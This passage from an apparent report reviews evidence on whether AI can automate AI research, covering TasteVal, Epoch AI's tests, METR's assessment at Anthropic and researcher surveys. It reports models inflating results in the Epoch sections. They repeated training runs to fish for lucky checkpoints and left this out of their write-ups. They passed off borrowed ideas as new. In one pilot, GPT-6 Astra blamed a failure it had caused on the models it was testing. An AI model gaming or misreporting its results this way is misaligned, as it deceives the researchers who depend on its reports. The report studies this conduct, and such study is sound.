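The November date also doesn't vindicate the original one, even though both fall in 2027. The April 2025 model gave August 2027 partly because of errors, and its corrected median was more than two years later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later about 75%. If an SAR arrives in 2027, the scenario's date will have been right, but only partly because of its timelines model.

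Intermediate predictions can be tested sooner than the final dates. One of the August model's proved wrong within three months. The filtered runs provide another, since half of them contain an SAR by about the end of February 2027. If Anthropic still depends on its human researchers in March, discarding those runs too will give a later date.

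## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

The AI Futures Project's modellers had to set the value of research taste by judgement, because nobody had measured it in AI. Benchmarks like METR's mostly measure whether AI can finish tasks defined by others, but an SAR would also have to decide what to try and interpret the results. During 2026, several groups tested these abilities directly by giving AI agents research problems and comparing their work with human researchers' work.

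### Research with a clear target

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs and interprets experiments once it has a problem to solve, which is one part of research taste. It introduces eight new tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each task has a numerical score that can rise far above what an expert is likely to reach.

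To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 (a common AI chip) and reported back. The first model then designed the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours had passed. The 24 human experts, at least two for each task, worked through the same coding agent with the same budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

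Their main measure is compute efficiency. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient.

| Model | Compute efficiency (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 2.3 |

An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because efficiency often differs greatly from task to task. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in this estimate. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

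If that pace lasted from October 2026 to the end of 2027, efficiency would rise from 2.3 to about 74 times that of the best expert. But the interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the same extrapolation could give anything from 18 to more than 1,000 times.

The best models' final scores after 40 hours improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Progress in a typical research effort slows over time, which may explain part of the difference between this and the trend in efficiency. Suppose an expert reaches 40% of the final score after four hours, 50% after five, 90% after 20 and 100% after 40. Raising a model's final score from 40% to 50% then makes it 1.25 times as efficient, while raising it from 90% to 100% makes it twice as efficient. Steady improvement in results can therefore look like an acceleration in efficiency as models approach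 the expert's level.

The measure that matters depends on what limits research. A company short of chips gains a lot from reaching the same result with half the computing power, while one that needs better results than anyone has yet found should pay more attention to the final scores.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, and its tasks are tiny next to the training of a leading model. Every task comes with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of this by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A similar drop would put Opus 5.5 at about 1.1, roughly level with the best expert. (The comparison is harsh on the models, because the experts had worked with the score in view, and four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant.)

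Agents can also manage a budget for AI research. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when given more money. In 28% of attempts, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained one from scratch, which goes beyond adjusting settings.

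### Inventing a method

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the models' work was by having a model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature. Most of the weaker submissions followed a standard recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined several known methods. No submission contained a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, found none either.

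The company Prime Intellect reached a similar result in its own trial of agents without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Epoch AI designed a test of whether AI can invent new training methods (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to devise a new way of training a model after its initial training stage, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

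On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and part of its score came from repeated runs that fell outside the task. At equal training time and without those runs, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, only 2% according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

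Knowing the published method was not enough to fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short of the original even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So part of the difficulty was making a good idea work, which takes patience with early failures.

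The test had no human comparison. SDPO is a published success, and nobody counted the ideas that other researchers tried and dropped that year. A human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might well have found nothing comparable. TasteVal did include human experts, and none of them invented anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method. So the two studies show that AI rarely invents methods in a few days, but they don't show that a typical expert would do better in the same time.

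### Research without a score

The hardest of these tests was open-ended, with no numerical score to improve. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions. The team then gave AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days to produce a paper. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

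The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both papers. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents had quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

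When reviewing their own drafts, the agents had noticed many of the faults that the experts later found, but they added caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments. A second trial with a different model and software produced the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the project, had previously argued against short timelines. They acknowledge that this could influence their work, and recruited some collaborators who disagree with them. Those collaborators still differ over whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to an early plan.

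Models also seem to have weak judgement when choosing a problem, which TasteVal doesn't test. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

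### An employee's standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those expectations on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

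In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own limit had caused them.

The November round included newer models and reached the same overall conclusion, but the results varied more. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

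An average of 82% could be close to useful automation or far from it, depending largely on whether the other 18% is easy to fix. *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reported that its best agent completed about 60–70% of the steps in demanding research projects but finished only 3% of the projects without error. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 95% per step it would complete 60% of projects, and at 99% it would complete 90%. Completed projects can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

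The choice of test tasks can hide such a change. Epoch AI removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. If evaluators keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always look unready on the ones that remain.

### Felt and measured speed

None of these studies measured how much AI speeds people up, a quantity that several of the November forecasts depend on. Asking people who use AI is the easiest way to estimate it, but METR's best-known experiment shows why relying on their answers is risky.

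In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

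That slowdown estimate is now out of date. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slight slowdown, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger because the trial was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task had taken. It decided to redesign the experiment.

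Developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, and that finding has stayed relevant longer than the slowdown itself. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff have estimated to about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, since results from 16 developers using early-2025 tools can't supply a correction for a different company more than a year later. An error of that size would still matter, because it would lower the gain per ECI point from about 9% to about 6% across the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

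By 2026 the two methods were probably biased in opposite directions. Self-reports from people who like a tool may overstate its benefit, and a trial will understate the benefit if those people avoid taking part.

### Whether the weak part must improve first

The results of these experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. Agents do well when someone else sets the goal and scores the work. In TasteVal, an auditor found no rule-breaking in the newest models' final submissions, partly because the designers had left few ways to cheat. In Epoch AI's invention test, where the models wrote up their own results, they presented lucky results as progress. Even in TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

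This matches how AI companies divide the work, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026). AI agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects test their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that research can speed up explosively while people have to do that part. They cite Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster and people do the other 20% at their old pace, the total speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100), or 4.8-fold. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above fivefold. The human share could also grow, since people have to check every result that an agent may have inflated.

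There are good reasons to think a sharp speed-up doesn't need to wait. A fivefold gain would be dramatic, and a few people with good ideas could direct a very large number of agents. Much useful research may also need little invention, as the experts' own submissions to TasteVal suggest. Choosing better experiments also saves computing power, which many economists expect to be the scarcest input. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each extra ECI point increases what researchers can learn from a given amount of experimental computing by about 15%. Adding this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model makes the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself under most of their assumptions.

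However, that calculation assumes AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and under none once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation also assumes that efficiency on small tasks with a clear score grows at the same rate as efficiency in a company's real research.

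Research could therefore become several times faster with the abilities that agents already have, but self-reinforcing acceleration probably requires much better judgement, and so does an SAR. A company would not rely solely on AI researchers that repeated training runs until one looked good and then reported the result as a discovery. For an SAR to arrive in 2027, the agents' weakest skills would have to improve a great deal within about a year.

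When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured growth in taste into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They had to assume that the parts of taste they had not measured, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

### How long the results stay current

Epoch AI's invention test was partly out of date when it appeared. Developers released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 between the task's design and the write-up. Both models had probably learned about SDPO in training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they could invent it. If Jaffe and Sherburn had published when Opus 4.8 was the best model available, they would have reported that AI was slightly less efficient than the best experts, a conclusion that results from Opus 5.5 reversed within the same year.

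Opinions about the limits of AI have proved just as unreliable. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking essay quoted the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". By the end of November, AI had helped settle two Millennium Prize Problems.

Some of the agents' poor judgement may also be easy to correct. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and stated when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, but the interval for the efficiency gain included zero.

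Some measures are improving more slowly. A six-month-old result is too low by a factor of four for compute efficiency, which doubles every three months, but by only about a third for the quality of the final result, which doubles every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the score of an experiment before anyone ran it, a skill that would let a researcher skip the experiments least worth running. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they will close 90% of it in October 2030.

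## What has been observed inside AI companies

Researchers outside the AI companies mostly test released models on small budgets. Company staff use stronger, unreleased models for real research and can count what those models produce. This evidence is more direct than a benchmark score, but outsiders see only what the companies publish.

### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per person had stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy. It climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity,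 not quality.

Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose a researcher's output is a Cobb–Douglas function of code and everything else, with equal weights. Eight times as much code with no change in the rest then gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much output. If code has a weight of one third, the gain is twofold. Kwa (2026) estimated the gain from coding agents using several standard economic models and got more than twofold with each. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which Anthropic's caveat gives reason to doubt. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

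Anthropic published test results at the same time. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and Anthropic released them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

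### What the risk reports left out

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which discuss whether its models could automate research. The February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Claude. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR judged the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

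METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

By August, the speed-up had become the main issue. In its next risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so models were improving without scoring higher.

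The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

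The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. The company crosses the threshold when capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

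### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a company's research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask for or receive access to try those models. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

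Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them and found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

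| Method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same data, other choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4x |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Changing the difficulty assumption produced much of the wider range, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

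Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4x. The Anthropic-only analysis may have understated the company's earlier figures, in which case 1.9x is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4x may be too low.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It believes that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the overall pace is 1.9x, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a pace of about 1.7x from AI alone. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their November forecasts.

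The interviews suggest how AI might contribute to the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

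### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

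In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the benchmarks do. This is reasonable, since METR reached its conclusion after seeing both. But METR also warned that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it, so readers might still disagree about the cause even if the redactions were lifted.

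METR published a graph of the change in the AECI slope, so outsiders can check that claim to some extent. Because of the redactions, they cannot check the 80% attributed to AI or the absence of a bottleneck, which matter more for a forecast.

Other details make it harder to rely on METR's judgement alone. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed both facts, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies.

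### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates in three steps how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. Suppose algorithms normally supply 60% of the growth in effective compute and chips 40%. If overall growth doubles while the chips' contribution stays the same, algorithms must supply 160% of the old total, so they must improve 1.6 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

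The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so that research effort grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The answer depends heavily on the overall pace. With the same 60% share for software and the same square root, the first two steps give:

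| Overall pace caused by AI | Required pace of software progress | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.5x | 2.3x |
| 1.7x | 2.2x | 4.7x |
| 2x | 2.7x | 7.1x |
| 3x | 4.3x | 19x |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Since the acceleration had already lasted for months, Cotra raised the estimate to about 10x, but stressed that the uplift actually required could be much higher or lower.

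This allowance may be too small. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 in the growth equation, and software efficiency normally triples every year. After three months of improving 2.7 times as fast, software efficiency is about 1.6 times as high as it would have been. Research effort must then rise by another factor of 1.6, which takes about 2.5 times as much labour. The required uplift therefore rises from 7x to about 18x in three months, and to about 44x in six. If AI raises the overall pace by only 1.7x, the required uplift is about 9x after three months, close to Cotra's figure.

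A long acceleration from labour alone would therefore require a larger uplift than even Anthropic's staff have reported. Either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than assumed, or the acceleration is smaller or has other causes, such as extra compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its earlier trend would have supplied, the required uplift would fall from 7x to about 3.6x. This could have happened even if training compute did not grow faster.

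### The staff's figure of 12x

Cotra observes that 10x "lines up surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff report. In October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The two numbers also agree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Cotra's 10x means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Poll respondents may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. Even if they were right about their speed, some of the extra work may have been worth less. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.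 The same ratio would reduce 12x to between 5.6x and 8x, before allowing for people misjudging their own speed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, raised similar doubts about earlier staff figures. With a 4x uplift, it argued, Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI at all and staff who worked four times as fast. It called such an uplift very unlikely.

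Cotra's reasoning can also run in reverse. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 1.15–1.2x, because engineering is only part of research labour, and labour and software are only part of what drives progress. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15–1.3x in 2026. If METR is right, either AI helps researchers far more than such estimates assumed, or more of that help translates into overall progress.

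### How much the AECI data can show

One year of data from one company can be explained in more than one way. Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single jump in capability, with Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, the figure in one of Anthropic's own model reports, to 1.9x.

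A jump could still explain part of the change. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as released ones, and suspects they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the graph has fewer independent observations than points.

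METR also warned that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. This fits nostalgebraist's explanation, in which Anthropic benefited from reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did. METR believes that causes other than AI were important at the start, so it disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about why progress stayed fast in 2026. Most of the evidence that could settle the question is redacted.

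AECI also covers only tasks with gradable answers. A company that tunes its models to such tasks can raise its score without improving the models' research as much. Small differences in scores become harder to interpret as models approach the top of the benchmarks. METR regards the link between scores and broader abilities in real work as uncertain.

Commercial interests make Anthropic's account harder to judge. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its research is accelerating. But Anthropic's public statement in August gave a less dramatic impression than its private one, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds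 that the material was commercially sensitive.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI tools caused the acceleration at Anthropic, other companies with strong tools should show a similar acceleration. OpenAI, which has published a lot about how much it uses agents, announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning agents that can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, according to Fortune (2026).

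These figures measure how much agents work, which can grow without a matching rise in useful results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) therefore also covers outputs, including the number of experiments and a version of the ECI for OpenAI's own models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) highlights some of the results for specific kinds of work. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

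The 46% figure implies that the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's real research is roughly three hours. On METR's tasks, the best models have a horizon of about a working week, around 13 times as long. OpenAI's agents can therefore save researchers a lot of time but are still far from replacing them.

Google has reported less change. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. Since METR's estimate for Anthropic refers to the same month, either the two companies differ greatly or the two assessments measure acceleration differently. Google's finding covers the whole research process, whereas METR's 1.9x is about benchmark scores.

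The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work shrinks when the comparison uses the same models for both. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are then 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. One possible reply to his argument is that Anthropic is far ahead, and detailed figures from the company would help test this.

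### From one year to the next two

A doubled pace means four years of earlier progress in the next two calendar years. That would be extraordinary, but it is much less than a runaway acceleration. AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. Taking 15 as the old rate, the possibilities from October 2026 to October 2028 look like this:

| Pace over the two years | Progress, in years at the old rate | Rise in AECI |
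|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 2 | 30 points |
| Stays at 1.3x | 2.6 | 39 points |
| Stays at 2x | 4 | 60 points |
| Stays at 3x | 6 | 90 points |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every year | 8.7 | 130 points |

In the more dramatic possibility Cotra describes, each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's main analysis can't test this, because it fits one straight line to the data before October 2025 and another to the data after it. Comparing the two lines shows that the average pace increased, but not whether it was still rising.

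The acceleration is also recent, having begun in October 2025. By the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has, it could continue until late 2027. The part caused by AI is probably more recent, since other factors contributed heavily at the start. METR did not find a bottleneck, but this applies only to the next year. The second year of a two-year forecast therefore has much less support than the first.

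Forecasters also risk counting the acceleration twice. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the pace before October 2025, but recent time-horizon trends already include models from 2026. A forecaster who takes a date from one of those trends and then halves the wait would count some of the same progress again.

We may not be able to tell in the next few months which path Anthropic is on. From October 2026 to April 2027, a steady 2x pace would add 15 points to AECI, and a pace that doubles every year would add about 18. Over the full year to October 2027, the gains would be 30 and 43 points, a difference that is much easier to see if the benchmarks can still measure it.

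## What researchers and forecasting panels expect

Few people who study AI have used an unreleased model or seen Anthropic's private data. Surveys collect the views of the rest, including thousands of researchers who have never published a forecast. They also show how much an expert's answer depends on how the question is asked.

### Surveys of thousands of researchers

Grace and colleagues send their survey to people who have recently published in leading AI venues. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses. The October 2023 survey, the largest of AI researchers up to then, covered six venues and received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people invited.

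A low response rate can bias a survey's results if people with unusual views about the future are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that people from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest. These findings make bias from traits such as age or field less likely, but they can't rule out that people interested in AI timelines were more likely to answer.

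Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average all the curves. These are the years in which the average reached 50%:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
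| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the next survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those last two surveys. But researchers barely changed their forecasts for the 32 specific tasks included in both, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine-learning paper. On average, the expected dates came only one year closer, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Distant dates shift more than near ones when people revise their view of the pace of progress, but a gap this large suggests that much of the 13-year move reflected a change in general outlook rather than new knowledge about particular abilities.

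In the 2023 survey, the most interesting figure for a two-year forecast is the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The average curve gave that chance although HLMI is much harder to reach than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). But the average doesn't show how widely respondents' answers varied. It would be 10% if everyone gave a 10% chance, or if a fifth of respondents gave 50% and the rest gave zero.

The figure is also less informative about timing than it seems. With a median 24 years away, the constant-hazard formula gives an 11% chance within four years, almost exactly the surveyed figure. For full automation of labour, with a median 93 years away, the formula gives a 10% chance within 14 years, and the average curve reached 10% in 2037, then 14 years away. For the early years, the researchers' collective forecast therefore looks like one made with no idea of how much work remains.

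Both survey rounds are now out of date. Respondents answered the later one before OpenAI introduced reasoning models. They expected solving a Millennium Prize problem to be among the last of 39 tasks that AI would achieve, but AI did it less than three years later.

More recent polling has covered what researchers think should happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This shows how widespread concern has become, but it doesn't establish when researchers expect AGI, since someone could want a slowdown whether they expect it in 2030 or in 2060.

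### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues randomly divided their respondents between two versions of every timing question. Half named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half estimated the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

If the chance each year is constant until the event happens, the resulting medians of 17 and 34 years away imply two-year chances of about 8% and 4%. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the difference must come from the question. One plausible explanation is that people treat the numbers in the question as hints. A list that starts at ten years makes ten years seem early, while naming the year when the chance reaches 10% requires people to think of an early date. Whatever the reason, a twofold difference between two separate surveys need not mean that their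 respondents disagree about AI.

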